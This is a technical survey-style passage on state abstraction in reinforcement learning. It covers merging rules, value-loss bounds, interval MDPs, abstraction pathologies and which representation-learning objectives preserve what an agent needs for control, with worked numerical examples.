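The weights do affect the values that the abstract MDP predicts. In this table, the first row gives the true values when X = 0, and the other rows give the abstract MDP's predictions. "Almost always" means that the agent tries the other action just often enough to estimate its immediate reward. The weights are rounded.

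| Source of the data | Weight of the state worth 3 | Solid | Dashed |
|---|---|---|---|
| True values | – | 3 | 2 |
| Policy that almost always takes solid | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Both actions equally often | 0.5 | 2 | 3 |
| Policy that almost always takes dashed | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Suppose a team fits the model to data in which both actions are equally common. The model predicts 3 for dashed, so the team deploys dashed and observes 2. The team might reasonably blame the shortfall on outdated data and refit the model to data collected by the deployed policy. The new model predicts 2 for dashed, which matches what the team then observes, and only 1 for solid, so the team has no reason to try solid.

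Switching to solid does not fix the model either. Once most of the data come from solid, the model correctly predicts 3 for solid but predicts 4 for dashed, so the solver picks dashed again. The forecast for each policy is accurate when the data come from that policy, but the comparison between the two is wrong in every row. The team therefore cannot find the mistake by comparing the deployed policy's forecast with its outcome. They would have to try both actions and compare the total returns.

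A smooth learning curve doesn't show that merging kept the optimal policy either. *Answer-Set-Programming-based Abstractions for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states that Q-learning on merged states has no general guarantee of converging or of finding an optimal policy. In the paper's tests on four environments, returns on the merged states stayed high and steady after initial learning, and the agent reached policies of acceptable quality in fewer episodes than ordinary Q-learning. These are real advantages, but an agent that drops Y in the four-state task would also have a learning curve that rises quickly and then stays flat at 2.

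### Learning good behaviour despite the merger

The four-state agent goes wrong because it values an action by its reward plus the value of the merged state that follows. Policy search instead compares whole policies by the returns they actually earn. The merged states allow only four deterministic policies. Taking solid first earns 3 whatever comes next, taking dashed twice earns 2, and taking dashed and then solid earns 1, so policy search correctly chooses solid as the first action.

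Under the action rule, the best expressible policy is always ground-optimal, so an exhaustive search with accurate returns would find an optimal policy. Walsh and colleagues say only that policy search "may still be effective", and there are practical reasons for caution. Two actions and twelve blocks already give 4,096 deterministic policies, so most methods search locally and can stop at a policy that no small change improves. Returns are also noisy, and the agent has to run each policy or estimate its return without relying on the merged values.

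Jong and Stone keep value learning but merge states only inside options. An option is an action that may last many steps, defined by the states where it can start, a policy to follow, and a rule for when to stop. The policy inside the option ignores the irrelevant variables, while a higher-level agent still sees the full state and chooses between options and ordinary actions. The option stops when it leaves the region where the variables seem irrelevant. It also stops with a probability of 1 per cent at every step inside that region, so that the agent can escape a bad abstraction. When the option stops, it receives a bonus equal to the higher-level agent's current estimate of the value of the full state it has reached.

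In the four-state task, an option that drops Y could still learn to take dashed twice. The higher-level agent can tell the two states with X = 1 apart, so it would value the option at 2 and the ordinary solid action at 3, and would choose solid. This safeguard requires the higher level to keep every ground state, so the overall table of values does not shrink. The benefit is faster learning inside the options.

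Jong and Stone tried the method on Taxi, a standard task in which a taxi on a five-by-five grid collects a passenger from one of four places and drops them at another. The taxi's position, the passenger's position and the destination together give 500 states. Until the passenger is on board, the destination doesn't affect the taxi's best move, but it does affect the length of the later trip, so V\* differs between destinations. Dropping the destination before pick-up therefore satisfies the action rule but breaks the action-and-value rule, which is why Jong and Stone need to confine this abstraction to an option.

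They ran Q-learning 25 times on the full task, for about 75,000 steps each time, to find out which variables they could ignore. This is far more work than solving the task once, so it is worthwhile only if the agent can reuse the result in similar tasks, which was their aim.

### How much each rule saves

Walsh and colleagues had the same aim and compared three of the rules in a small grid world. The state has four variables: the X and Y position, a Color and a Counter. Color and Counter each run from 0 to d − 1 and then return to 0. The agent can raise either by 1 from anywhere in the grid. Raising Counter always carries a penalty of 1, while raising Color carries a penalty of 1 plus the current value of Color. Neither action benefits the agent.

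They solved the small source task, applied each rule to it, and kept only the variables that rule needed. They then used those variables in larger tasks with a higher limit d.

| Rule | Variables kept | Growth in the number of states with d | Optimal policy in the larger task? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No merging | Color, Counter, Y, X | d² | Yes |
| Q\* | Color, Y, X | d | Yes |
| Action-and-value | Y, X | None | Yes |
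| Action | X | None | No |

The counter can be dropped first because it changes neither the rewards nor the best route. The Q\* rule must keep color because the value of raising it depends on its current level, but the action-and-value rule can drop it because an optimal agent never raises it. With d = 10, the full problem has 100 states per grid position, the Q\* rule leaves ten, and the action-and-value rule leaves one.

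The action rule also drops Y, because the same action is best throughout each column of the grid. But cells in a column have different values, and standard planning on X alone gives a suboptimal policy in the larger tasks. Walsh and colleagues measure success by how much faster the agent finds an optimal policy, so the abstraction with only X scores zero. They conclude that the action-and-value rule gives the smallest models that still guarantee optimal planning.

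How far the abstraction can shrink the state space depends on the rewards. If a later task rewarded the agent for raising Color, the best action could depend on Color, and an abstraction that keeps only Y and X might no longer express the optimal policy. To reduce this risk, Walsh and colleagues solve several source tasks and keep every variable that matters in at least one. They warn that the chosen variables may still be insufficient if there are few source tasks or the target task is unusual.

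In the four-state task, changing one reward makes the unsafe merger safe. Suppose dashed gives a reward of 3 instead of 1 in the poorer state with X = 1. Both states with X = 1 are then worth 3 and share dashed as a best action, so dropping Y satisfies the action-and-value rule. From X = 0, dashed is now the best choice, worth 1 + 3 = 4. The abstraction φ is the same in both versions, so the variables alone don't determine whether it is safe.

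When the reward changes, the model rule is the easiest to recheck. The transitions between blocks stay the same, so the engineer only has to check that each action's new reward is still equal across the states in each block. Under the other rules, equal rewards within a block are not enough, because merged states may lead to different blocks, and the new reward may have changed the values of those blocks. Rechecking those rules generally requires solving the problem again.

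### Merging states whose actions have different names

All five rules compare the same action in both states, so in a symmetrical environment they miss mergers that would be safe if the agent also translated its actions. *Bounding Performance Loss in Approximate MDP Homomorphisms*, by Taylor, Precup and Panangaden, gives the example of a cross-shaped grid with a central cell and four arms of six cells each. The reward is at the centre, and each move succeeds with probability 0.8. No two of the 25 cells satisfy the model rule, even though going south from the tip of the north arm is equivalent to going north from the tip of the south arm.

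An MDP homomorphism, a concept introduced by Ravindran and Barto, allows such mergers. It consists of a function f that maps ground states to abstract states and, for each ground state s, a function g_s that maps actions in s to abstract actions. Two conditions must hold for every state s and action a:

- The reward for a in s equals the abstract reward for g_s(a) in f(s).
- The probability that a leads from s to each block equals the abstract probability that g_s(a) leads from f(s) to that block.

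In the cross, f can map each cell to its distance from the centre, which leaves seven abstract states. The abstract action "inwards" means south in the north arm, north in the south arm, and so on. To use the abstract-optimal policy, the agent looks up the abstract action for its block and translates it into an action for its cell. The resulting policy is optimal in the original problem.

The translation is essential. Without it, the four merged tips would not share a best action, since south leads inwards from one tip and into the outer edge at another. The agent also still needs to know which arm it is in. A homomorphism therefore reduces the work of planning and learning, but it doesn't allow the designer to remove a sensor.

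Taylor and colleagues prove that two states can be merged by some homomorphism exactly when each action in one state has a matching action in the other, with the same reward and the same probability of reaching each block. They ran a merging algorithm based on this idea, and it quickly reduced the cross to six or seven blocks.

### Two results from 2025

The model rule and homomorphisms both require merged states to behave identically. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) prove in *Homomorphic Mappings for Value-Preserving State Aggregation in Markov Decision Processes* that a weaker condition is enough for what they call optimal policy equivalence, which means that every optimal policy of the original problem corresponds to an optimal policy of the smaller one, and vice versa.

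Their condition concerns the process that results from fixing a policy. Each abstract state u has a probability distribution ν over ground states, which serves as the weighting. If a ground state is drawn from the distribution for u and the agent takes one step under the policy, the resulting distribution over ground states must be a mixture of the abstract states' ν distributions. When the abstract states are separate blocks, ν always gives the probability that an agent in a block is in each of its members, however it arrived there. The fixed weighting then exactly matches a belief based on history, for which it is usually a crude substitute.

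Under this condition, the value of an abstract state equals the ν-weighted average of the values of its ground states. Members of a block may have different values, which only the action rule allows among the rules of Li and colleagues. If the condition holds for every ground policy, a policy that is best in every ground state also has the highest averages, so it remains optimal in the smaller problem. The reverse holds only if ν also gives every ground state some weight. Otherwise, a policy could act badly in a state that the averages leave out and still appear optimal.

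Despite what the theorem's name suggests, a policy can meet its condition and still need the information that the abstraction discards. In the earlier coin-toss example, each toss sets a red or blue context, and the matching action earns a reward. If both contexts are merged into a single abstract state with equal weights, every ground policy meets the condition, because the next context is always a fair toss. The abstract reward in this theory is the average of what the ground policy earns, so the policy that matches the colour is correctly credited with 1 per step. A policy that depends only on the merged state earns an average of 0.5. The abstract problem therefore ranks the ground policies correctly, but an agent still needs to know the colour to follow the best one.

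Sources disagree on whether bisimulation is equivalent to the model rule, which Li and colleagues call model irrelevance. Congeduti and Oliehoek treat the two as equivalent, but *On the relation of bisimulation, model irrelevance, and corresponding regret bounds* reports that model irrelevance implies bisimulation and not the reverse, so bisimulation can give coarser abstractions. The disagreement probably comes from different definitions, since Taylor and colleagues define bisimilar states as having equal rewards and equal probabilities of reaching each block, which is the same condition that Abel gives for model irrelevance. The guarantee depends on which equalities a method enforces, so a label such as "bisimulation" is not enough for choosing an abstraction.

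Exact equalities are hard to find in real data under any of these definitions. Taylor and colleagues call homomorphisms brittle because a tiny change in one reward or probability can separate equivalent states. They also consider exact matching unsuitable when the model is estimated from data. Two states with the same true transition probabilities will seldom produce exactly the same counts. Congeduti and Oliehoek add that most real problems contain few or no identical situations, so an exact rule would barely shrink the state space.

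## Merging states that are only nearly alike

Most practical abstractions therefore merge states that differ a little. Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2016), in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, calculated how much return this can cost. They set a tolerance ε and merge two states only if a chosen quantity differs by at most ε for every action. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the abstract-optimal policy loses at most the following amounts, where N is the number of ground states and m the number of actions:

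| What must agree to within ε | Largest possible value loss |
|---|---|
| Q\* | 2ε / (1 − γ)² |
| Rewards, and the probability of reaching each block | 2ε(1 + γ(N − 1)) / (1 − γ)³ |
| Each action's share of the summed Q\* | 2ε(m / (1 − γ) + k) / (1 − γ)² |
| Each action's share after replacing Q\* with e^Q\* | 2ε(m / (1 − γ) + εk + k) / (1 − γ)² |

Two states can have matching shares even when their values are far apart, so the last two rules also require the sums for merged states to differ by at most kε.

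The first row is the same as Hutter's bound, but the proof is different. It uses a process that follows the abstract MDP for T steps and then switches to the original problem. With T = 0, the process's values are exactly Q\*. Each extra abstract step averages over states that differ by at most ε, and discounting shrinks the later errors, so the total error is at most ε + γε + γ²ε + …, which is ε / (1 − γ). As before, a single choice then loses at most 2ε / (1 − γ) in value, and choosing this way at every step loses at most 2ε / (1 − γ)².

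The bounds in the other rows follow from showing that the merged states also have similar Q\* values. The argument for the last row wrongly replaces e^x with 1 + x, which is accurate only near zero, whereas Q\* can reach 10 at a discount factor of 0.9. Take two states whose three actions have Q\* values of 10, 5 and 0 in one and 10, 0 and 5 in the other. The sums are equal and the shares differ by less than 0.007, so the argument implies that each action's Q\* values in the two states differ by at most about 0.2, but those of the second and third actions differ by 5. The bound may still be true, but this proof does not establish it.

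### What the bounds guarantee

Like Hutter's bound, the bound in the first row guarantees nothing for ε = 0.01 at a discount factor of 0.99. It is informative only if ε is below (1 − γ)/2, so at 0.99, merged states would have to agree to within 0.005 on values that can be as large as 100. The bound in the second row requires an even smaller ε, below about 0.00006 with 100 ground states and a discount factor of 0.9.

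These worst-case limits hold for every starting state, every weighting and every MDP that meets the condition. The actual loss can be far smaller.

Abel and colleagues tested the Q\* rule on five small problems with a discount factor of 0.95 and equal weights in each block. They solved each problem first and then merged states in random order wherever the tolerance allowed. Because this method requires solving the full problem, the tests show only how far a problem can shrink. Merging lost no value in a ten-state chain and very little in a grid with hidden mines. In a random problem with 100 states, no two states had identical Q\* values, so the exact rule merged nothing. Larger tolerances made that problem smaller but gradually reduced value.

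Abel and colleagues tested a version of Taxi with 626 states. With ε between 0.02 and 0.025, merging reduced the number of states without lowering the policy's value, although the bound allowed a loss of at least 16 out of a possible 20. Beyond 0.025, the value dropped sharply. Abel and colleagues explain that an agent in a task with a goal earns nothing once it lacks the information to reach the goal, whereas the random problem has many near-optimal policies. So in a task like Taxi, the safety of one tolerance is no evidence that a slightly larger one is safe.

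### Weighting states by how often the policy visits them

All these bounds hold for any weights, but Van Roy (2006) showed in *Performance Loss Bounds for Approximate Value Iteration with State Aggregation* that a particular choice of weights gives a much better guarantee. His agent uses merged states only to store values. To choose an action, it looks one step ahead from its ground state, so it can take different actions in different states of the same block.

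Let e be half the largest difference in V\* between two states in the same block. With arbitrary fixed weights, the value loss multiplied by 1 − γ, which is roughly the loss per step, is at most 4γe / (1 − γ). Van Roy proved that no better general bound exists for equal weights. If the weights instead match the share of time the resulting policy spends in each state, the loss per step, averaged over the states the policy visits, is at most 2γe. At a discount factor of 0.99, the two bounds are 396e and 1.98e.

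Van Roy's example, rewritten here with rewards in place of costs, shows where the difference comes from. It has very many numbered states, and φ keeps only whether the number is odd or even. State 1 gives a reward of 0 and leads back to itself. In state 2, the agent can move to state 1 for a reward of 0 or stay for a reward of −30. The remaining odd states each give a reward of −2 and lead to state 1. The remaining even states each give a reward of 2 and lead to state 2. In state 2, the agent should move to state 1. In this example, e is 1.

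With equal weights, states 1 and 2 have little effect on the block averages. The reward per step seems to be −2 in the odd block and 2 in the even block, so at a discount factor of 0.9 their values are close to −20 and 20. From state 2, moving then appears to be worth 0.9 × (−20) = −18 and staying −30 + 0.9 × 20 = −12. So the agent stays and loses 30 at every step forever, close to the limit of 36.

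With weights based on visits, states 1 and 2 get almost all the weight, because the agent spends almost all its time there. Both blocks are then worth about 0, and the agent moves without penalty. The proof depends on this correction, because when the weights match the policy's own visits, the predicted values, averaged over those visits, equal the policy's actual return. The agent therefore could not keep losing 30 per step while its model predicted a gain for the even block.

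These weights and the policy depend on each other. Van Roy warns that a consistent pair may not exist and that no known algorithm is sure to find one. Temporal-difference learning, a family of methods that update values from each observed step, uses such weights implicitly when the data come from the agent's current policy. If it converges, the better bound applies in a slightly modified form that allows for exploration. The bound covers only the states that the policy visits in the long run, so it would not have protected the agents in the icy maze, whose trouble began in situations outside their usual routes.

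### Keeping the range instead of the average

*Bounded Parameter Markov Decision Processes* (Givan, Leach and Dean, 1997) avoids choosing weights. For each block and action, it keeps the lowest and highest reward among the members, and the lowest and highest probability of reaching every other block. If an action reaches some block with probability 0.9 from one member and 0.1 from another, the model stores the interval from 0.1 to 0.9 instead of an average of 0.5. The result, often called an interval MDP, describes a family of MDPs.

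Solving it gives two values per block. The lower value comes from using the least favourable numbers in the intervals at every step, and the upper value from using the most favourable. V\* always lies between the two, because the original problem belongs to the family.

When the delivery robot has no battery reading, delivering earns between −20 and 10, charging earns 0, and both actions lead back to the single block. The upper value is 10 / (1 − 0.9) = 100, and the lower value is 0, which the robot gets by always charging. The true optimal values, 52.6 and 47.4, lie in between. The wide interval shows how uncertain the value is, which the averaged model's single forecast of 70 did not. The cautious policy is also safe, because always charging does earn 0, while the abstract-optimal policy earned −42.1.

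An interval can show that a decision is unsettled without showing which action is right. In the problem with two delivery doors, dropping the parcel earns between 2 and 10 once the doors are merged. Going left is then worth between 0.8 and 8, and going right between 1.8 and 9. The lower and upper bounds both favour going right, which is the wrong choice. Only the overlap between the ranges suggests that the engineer should look inside the block.

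Dean, Givan and Leach's *Model Reduction Techniques for Computing Approximately Optimal Solutions for Markov Decision Processes* (2013, first presented in 1997) uses these models for problems too large to list state by state. Its algorithm takes a tolerance ε and a description of the problem in terms of variables, finds blocks of states that behave alike to within ε, and solves the resulting interval MDP. *Speeding Up Planning in Markov Decision Processes via Automatically Constructed Abstractions* (2012) points out that this work gave no explicit limit on the loss. It derives a simple limit on the error in the abstract values. Looking one step ahead from each ground state with the true model changes these values, and the error is at most the largest change divided by 1 − γ. For the robot, the forecast of 70 becomes 73 on a full battery and 63 on a low one. The largest change is 7, so the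 forecast can be wrong by at most 70. The actual error on a low battery is 22.6.

### When a finer abstraction does worse

Splitting a block never makes the best expressible policy worse, but in an MDP it can make the values that a solver computes worse. Tagorti, Scherrer and colleagues proved this in *Abstraction Pathologies In Markov Decision Processes*. They had set out to prove that splitting can only tighten a lower bound on cost, as in classical planning, where actions have deterministic outcomes.

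The paper's first example uses equal weights. This version has 100 states, one action and no discounting. State 1 ends the task with a reward of 0. Each of states 2 to 10 leads to the next-numbered state without reward. States 11 to 100 each give a reward of 1 and end the task. Every state except state 1 is therefore worth 1.

If φ merges all 100 states, the block's value is 90/91, or 0.99. This is badly wrong only for state 1, and the average error is about 0.02. Splitting off states 1 to 10 makes the value of the remaining block exactly right, but the new block gets a value of 0.5. All ten of its states are then off by 0.5, and the average error rises to 0.05. The averaged model treats the agent as if it landed on a random member of the block at every step, so the agent is as likely to leave through state 1 with nothing as through state 10 on the way to a reward. In reality, an agent on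 the chain never reaches state 1. The large block averages in the same way, but its 90 good states keep the effect of this mistake small.

The example has no choices, but adding one makes the worse forecast lead to a worse policy. Suppose the agent begins in a separate state, where it can either take 0.7 and stop or enter the chain at state 2. With one large block, entering seems worth 0.99, so the agent enters and earns 1. After the split, entering seems worth only 0.5, so the agent takes 0.7.

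Intervals can get worse too. In the second example from Tagorti and colleagues, states 1, 2 and 3 each earn 1 per step. From each of them the agent stays among the three with probability 0.7 and moves to one of two worthless end states, 4 and 5, with probability 0.3. There is again no discounting. Merging the three states gives an exact value of 1/0.3 = 3.33, with no gap between the lower and upper values. Every way of splitting the block opens a gap:

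| Blocks after the split | Range for the pair | Range for the single state |
|---|---|---|
| {1, 2} and {3} | 2.89 to 3.89 | 3.02 to 3.72 |
| {1, 3} and {2} | 2.50 to 4.78 | 2.75 to 4.34 |
| {2, 3} and {1} | 2.25 to 5.29 | 2.90 to 4.11 |

From states 1 and 2, the separate chances of reaching {1, 2} and {3} vary but always add up to 0.7. The large block kept this total, but the split loses it because an interval MDP stores each range separately. After the first split, the ranges allow any total from 0.65 to 0.75, and the small difference builds up over repeated steps.

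Tagorti and colleagues prove that this cannot happen when all transitions are deterministic. They call the effect odd but perhaps not crucial in practice, and they leave open whether a useful method could always find a split that helps. Their second example starts from an unusually good abstraction. Once the two end states are also merged, this abstraction satisfies the model rule exactly, so no split could have improved it.

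Poker researchers had met the same problem earlier. Programs for large poker games usually solve a smaller game, in which similar hands count as one, and then play its solution in the full game. *Abstraction Pathologies in Extensive Games* (Waugh, Schnizlein and colleagues, 2009) showed that distinguishing more hands or allowing more bet sizes in the smaller game can make the resulting strategy easier for a perfect opponent to exploit. The effect can also occur without an opponent, as in both examples from Tagorti and colleagues, which have a single agent.

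### Why little data favours merging

A crude φ can beat a faithful one when data are scarce. Suppose there are 100 equally common states and the agent's choice does not affect which state comes next. In 90 of them, action a earns a reward of 1 with probability 0.6 and action b does so with probability 0.4. In the other ten, the probabilities are reversed. The agent has tried each action once in each state.

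An agent that keeps the states apart picks the better action only 60 per cent of the time, if it breaks ties at random, and earns 0.52 per step. An agent that merges them all has 100 samples of each action. It almost certainly picks action a and earns about 0.58 per step, even though a is the wrong choice in ten states. The finer agent needs roughly 20 samples of each action in each state to match this. With unlimited data it would reach 0.60, while the coarse agent would stay at 0.58.

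*Abstraction Selection in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* turns this trade-off into a formula. With probability at least 1 − δ, the policy learned through an abstraction loses at most

2 / (1 − γ)² × (approximation error + estimation error).

The approximation error is ε_R + γ R_max ε_T / (2(1 − γ)). Here R_max is the highest possible reward, ε_R is the largest gap between a state's reward and its block's average, and ε_T is the corresponding gap for transitions, added up over all destination blocks. More data does not change this term. The estimation error is

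R_max / (1 − γ) × √( ln(2Xm/δ) / 2n ),

where X is the number of abstract states, m the number of actions and n the smallest number of samples for any pair of abstract state and action.

With 100 states and four actions again, and 50 samples for each state-action pair, the estimation error is 3.1 at a discount factor of 0.9, rewards up to 1 and δ = 0.05. Merging the states into ten equal blocks gives each block-action pair 500 samples from the same data and reduces the error to 0.86. Merging is therefore preferable if its approximation error is below about 2.25. With a hundred times as much data, the approximation error would have to be below about 0.22. The formula is useful here only for comparing abstractions, because multiplying by 2 / (1 − γ)² = 200 gives limits far above 10, the highest possible return.

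Nobody knows the approximation error in advance, so the paper replaces it with a statistical test. The test compares a coarse abstraction with a finer one that splits its blocks:

1. Fit a model to the data using the coarse abstraction and compute its optimal Q-values.
2. Update these values by one step of lookahead, averaging the data separately within each of the finer blocks.
3. Choose the finer abstraction if any value changes by at least twice the finer abstraction's estimation error, calculated with δ/3 in place of δ. Otherwise keep the coarse one.

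If the two abstractions have the same optimal Q-values, only noise can change the values in the second step. The chosen abstraction's loss bound is then as good as the better candidate's, up to a factor proportional to 1 / (1 − γ), even if both abstractions are imperfect. With more than two candidates, each a refinement of the last, the proof requires the engineer to start from the coarsest and compare the current winner with each finer one in turn.

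The test strongly favours the coarse abstraction when data are scarce. In the example with 50 samples per pair, some value would have to change by about 6.6 for the test to reject the coarse abstraction, and no value can exceed 10. Keeping the coarse abstraction therefore doesn't show that the states it merges are alike, because there may be too little data to reveal a difference. The method also assumes that samples are independent and that someone has already proposed a nested set of candidate abstractions.

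### Acting and refining under an unknown error

*What Information Buys in Active Inference* also calculates how much the abstraction error costs an optimistic learner in tasks split into episodes of H steps. Let η_R be the largest difference in reward between two merged states, and η_P the largest total difference in their chances of reaching each block. The cost per episode is then of the order of

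H η_R + ½ H² η_P.

With ten steps, a reward difference of 0.01 and a transition difference of 0.02, this comes to 0.1 + 1 = 1.1, out of a highest possible return of 10. Transition differences add more because one wrong transition affects all later rewards.

Learning adds a further loss that depends on the number of abstract states, not ground states. Over K episodes, this loss grows only like √K, so its average per episode shrinks toward zero, while the loss from abstraction grows like K. The paper also proves that in the worst case no agent acting through the same φ can avoid the abstraction loss.

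Letting the agent choose φ helps only if it scores the candidate abstractions properly. Suppose it prefers the abstraction that best predicts its own next abstract state. An abstraction that merges two states with different best actions can predict its own labels very well, sometimes better than the correct abstraction does. Acting on it produces only more of those labels, so the agent never gets data that would lower its score, and the loss continues in every episode. The paper's alternative is to score every candidate by how well it predicts the reward plus the value of the next state, which is the same quantity for all candidates and is relevant to choosing actions. The loss then grows only like √K, provided that one of the candidates is exactly right.

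Guan, Maity and Tsiotras (2026), in *Performance-Driven Environment Abstraction with Multi-Timescale Learning*, change the blocks during training. They show that the abstract values differ from V\* by at most (2e + d) / (1 − γ), where e is again half the largest spread of V\* in a block. The term d measures the one-step lookahead loss from making all states in a block share an action. In the earlier coin-toss problem, both colours have the same V\*, so e is 0. The matching action earns 1 and any shared choice earns 0.5, so d is 0.5. At a discount factor of 0.9, the bound is 5, which equals the gap between the optimal value of 10 and the abstract value of 5.

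The algorithm stores the blocks as a tree, in which each split divides a square region into four. The values adapt fastest, the policy more slowly and the tree slowest, so that the policy can settle before the blocks change. Each block also keeps Q-estimates for the four parts it could be split into. If the best value in any part exceeds the best value of the whole block by at least 3(1 − γ)λ, where λ is a penalty the designer sets for each extra block, the algorithm splits the block. Otherwise it merges the parts again.

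The penalty λ affects which route the agent learns. In a maze of 256 cells with two narrow shortcuts, λ = 10 gave 34 blocks and a policy that ignored the shortcuts. With λ = 5, the algorithm kept 55 blocks and the agent used the shortcuts. Guan and colleagues also found that the agent needed the fewest episodes to reach the goal 95 per cent of the time when it started with a tree of medium depth. A single block gave too little information to guide the first splits, and a very fine tree left too much to learn.

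After Guan and colleagues moved the goal, an agent that kept its old tree learned fastest. But some regions near the old goal stayed divided more finely than necessary, because the agent stuck to its learned behavior and didn't try alternatives there. The tree is also built by evaluating only one split ahead, so it can miss a distinction that becomes useful only after two. Guan and colleagues leave guarantees for deeper searches to future work.

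## Learned encoders: which training objectives keep what control needs

An encoder's training loss implicitly determines which states are merged, because the encoder may discard any distinction that does not lower the loss. Suppose an encoder of limited size learns to reconstruct camera images of 10,000 pixels, and the loss is the average error per pixel. A traffic light that fills ten pixels has only a thousandth of the weight in that average. The encoder may therefore use its capacity for clouds and road texture, even though the light determines whether the car should stop.

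One network that works is weak evidence about its training loss, because a large encoder with no need to compress may keep information about the light even if the loss doesn't require it. In *Which Mutual-Information Representation Learning Objectives are Sufficient for Control?*, Rakelly, Gupta and colleagues (2021) therefore considered every representation that maximises a given objective. They call the objective sufficient only if all of these representations follow the Q\* rule, merging only states with equal Q\* values.

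### Three objectives based on prediction

The objectives they studied use mutual information. The entropy H(X) measures uncertainty about X in bits: a fair coin toss has 1 bit, and an equal choice among four options has 2. H(X | Y) is the average uncertainty about X that remains after seeing Y. Mutual information is the difference between the two:

I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y).

Let Zₜ be the representation at step t and Aₜ the action. The objectives are:

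- Forward: I(Zₜ₊₁; Zₜ, Aₜ), or how much the current representation and action reveal about the next representation.
- State-only: I(Zₜ₊ₖ; Zₜ), or how much the current representation alone reveals about the one k steps later.
- Inverse: I(Aₜ; Zₜ₊ₖ | Zₜ), or how much a later representation reveals about the action, given the current one.

Rakelly and colleagues prove that the forward objective is sufficient for every reward that depends only on the state. When the objective is maximized, the representation and the action predict the next state as accurately as the full state and the action do. With such a reward, the return depends only on future states, so knowing the full state does not improve the prediction of the return either. Two states with the same representation therefore have the same Q\* for every action.

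As they note, the forward objective can fail if the reward also depends on the action. In the earlier coin-toss problem, for example, the colour does not help predict the next state, so an encoder can drop it and still maximise forward information. The objective also requires the encoder to keep everything that is predictable, even irrelevant details such as a video playing in the background.

The state-only objective fails in a problem with four states. The agent moves from s₀ or s₃ to s₁ or s₂, then back to s₀ or s₃. Its action decides which state comes next, and only s₂ gives a reward. The action that leads to s₂ from s₀ leads to s₁ from s₃, so an optimal agent has to tell s₀ and s₃ apart. But if the behaviour policy picks both actions equally often, s₀ and s₃ have the same chances of leading to s₁ and s₂.

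If all four states are equally common, the objectives have these values:

| Representation | State-only information | Forward information | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| All states separate | 2 − 1 = 1 bit | 2 − 0 = 2 bits | 1.0 |
| s₀ and s₃ merged | 1.5 − 0.5 = 1 bit | 1.5 − 0.5 = 1 bit | 0.5 |

Merging s₀ and s₃ makes the next representation less varied and easier to predict by the same amount, so the state-only score stays at its maximum. The returns come from value iteration, a standard way to solve an MDP.

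The counterexample for the inverse objective has two states, x and y, that require different actions to reach a high reward. If the two actions in x and the two in y lead to four different places, the agent's action can be inferred from where it ends up, even without knowing whether it started in x or y. An encoder that merges x and y therefore still maximises inverse information, but the agent then has to act the same way in both, and value iteration again earns 0.5 instead of 1.0.

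Training the encoder to also predict the immediate reward does not fix the inverse objective. States x and y give the same immediate reward, and their rewards differ only one step later, so the encoder that merges them still predicts every immediate reward correctly.

### Losing the fruit and the gripper

Rakelly and colleagues also tested the objectives on images from a video game in which the agent moves a paddle left or right to catch a falling piece of fruit. They collected 50,000 transitions with a uniformly random policy, enough to cover the game's states, and trained an encoder with each objective. They then froze each encoder and trained agents on its output using Soft Actor-Critic, a standard algorithm, with five random seeds per experiment.

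The agent does not control the fruit, so the inverse encoder can predict the agent's actions without recording where the fruit is. Agents that used this encoder learned more slowly and ended with lower returns. A decoder made large errors when predicting the fruit's position from the representation. The representation had been compressed only as far as possible without making its action predictions worse, so the training loss did not show that information was missing.

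In a second version of the game, the paddle is a gripper that has to be open to catch the fruit. One action fully determines whether the gripper is open, so knowing whether it is open now doesn't help predict whether it will be open later. A decoder given the state-only representation did only about as well as guessing at whether the gripper was open. With that representation, the agent's best strategy was to move under the fruit and open or close the gripper at random. In both games, the forward encoder did at least as well as learning from images and reward alone.

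With ten randomly coloured circles in the background, the gap widened and the inverse encoder failed in both games. It also failed in the original game when the training data came from an optimal policy instead of a random one.

In another test, the researchers trained networks to predict Q\* directly from each representation. The average error was roughly the same for sufficient and insufficient encoders, but the policies based on the insufficient ones did worse. The researchers suggest that small errors in a few states can change behaviour a lot, so a low average error in Q-values is weak evidence that an encoder has kept what the agent needs.

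### Training for the Markov property

Allen and colleagues combine an inverse model with a second condition and prove that the two together make an abstraction Markov. The first condition is that two successive abstract states give the same probabilities for the action between them as the underlying ground states do. The second concerns an abstract state z and a ground state x′ that belongs to the next block z′:

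P(x′ | z) / P(x′) = P(z′ | z) / P(z′).

Each side compares how likely a state is straight after z with how common it is overall.

Their four-state problem, in which φ merges the two middle states, shows why the inverse model is not enough. Every move identifies its action both before and after the merger, so the first condition holds. But from the left end the agent can reach only the left middle state, which accounts for half of all visits to the merged pair. The left middle state's ratio is therefore twice the pair's, so the second condition fails.

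In training, one network predicts the action from two successive representations. Another learns to tell real pairs of successive states from shuffled ones (a contrastive task). Neither task requires rewards, and an encoder that gives every state the same output would do badly at both.

The theorem guarantees the Markov property for policies that act the same way in every state of a block, but the coin-toss problem showed that this property does not limit value loss. The conditions must also hold for every such policy at every step, whereas the training data come from only some of these policies. The first condition holds trivially if the behaviour policy is fixed and deterministic. Allen and colleagues expect the inverse loss to help most while the policy is still random or changing fast.

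One test of the method used a six-by-six grid in which the agent sees only a noisy image of its position. Over 300 seeds, a Q-learning agent using an encoder trained on random, reward-free exploration did as well as one that knew its exact coordinates. An encoder trained with the inverse loss alone did equally well, so this test does not show that the contrastive term adds anything. On a set of simulated robot tasks, agents that trained the encoder alongside the policy learned faster than a leading image-based method on four tasks and slower on one, and usually reached the same final performance.

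### Predicting rewards and the next representation

*DeepMDP* (Gelada, Kumar et al., 2019) trains an encoder together with a model of the abstract MDP, using two losses. The reward loss is the gap between the true reward and the reward predicted from the representation. The transition loss is the Wasserstein distance between the true and predicted distributions of the next representation. This distance is the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other, where work is the probability moved times how far it moves.

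Let L_R and L_P be the largest reward and transition losses over all states and actions. The model's optimal policy then has a value loss of at most

2L_R / (1 − γ) + 2γ K_R L_P / ((1 − γ)(1 − γK_P)).

K_R and K_P limit how quickly the predicted rewards and transitions change as the representation changes, and K_P must be below 1/γ. With γ = 0.9, both losses at 0.01 and both constants at 1, the bound is 0.2 + 1.8 = 2. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the highest possible return is 10. Raising K_P to 1.1 increases the second term from 1.8 to 18, so the bound exceeds the highest possible return and no longer guarantees anything.

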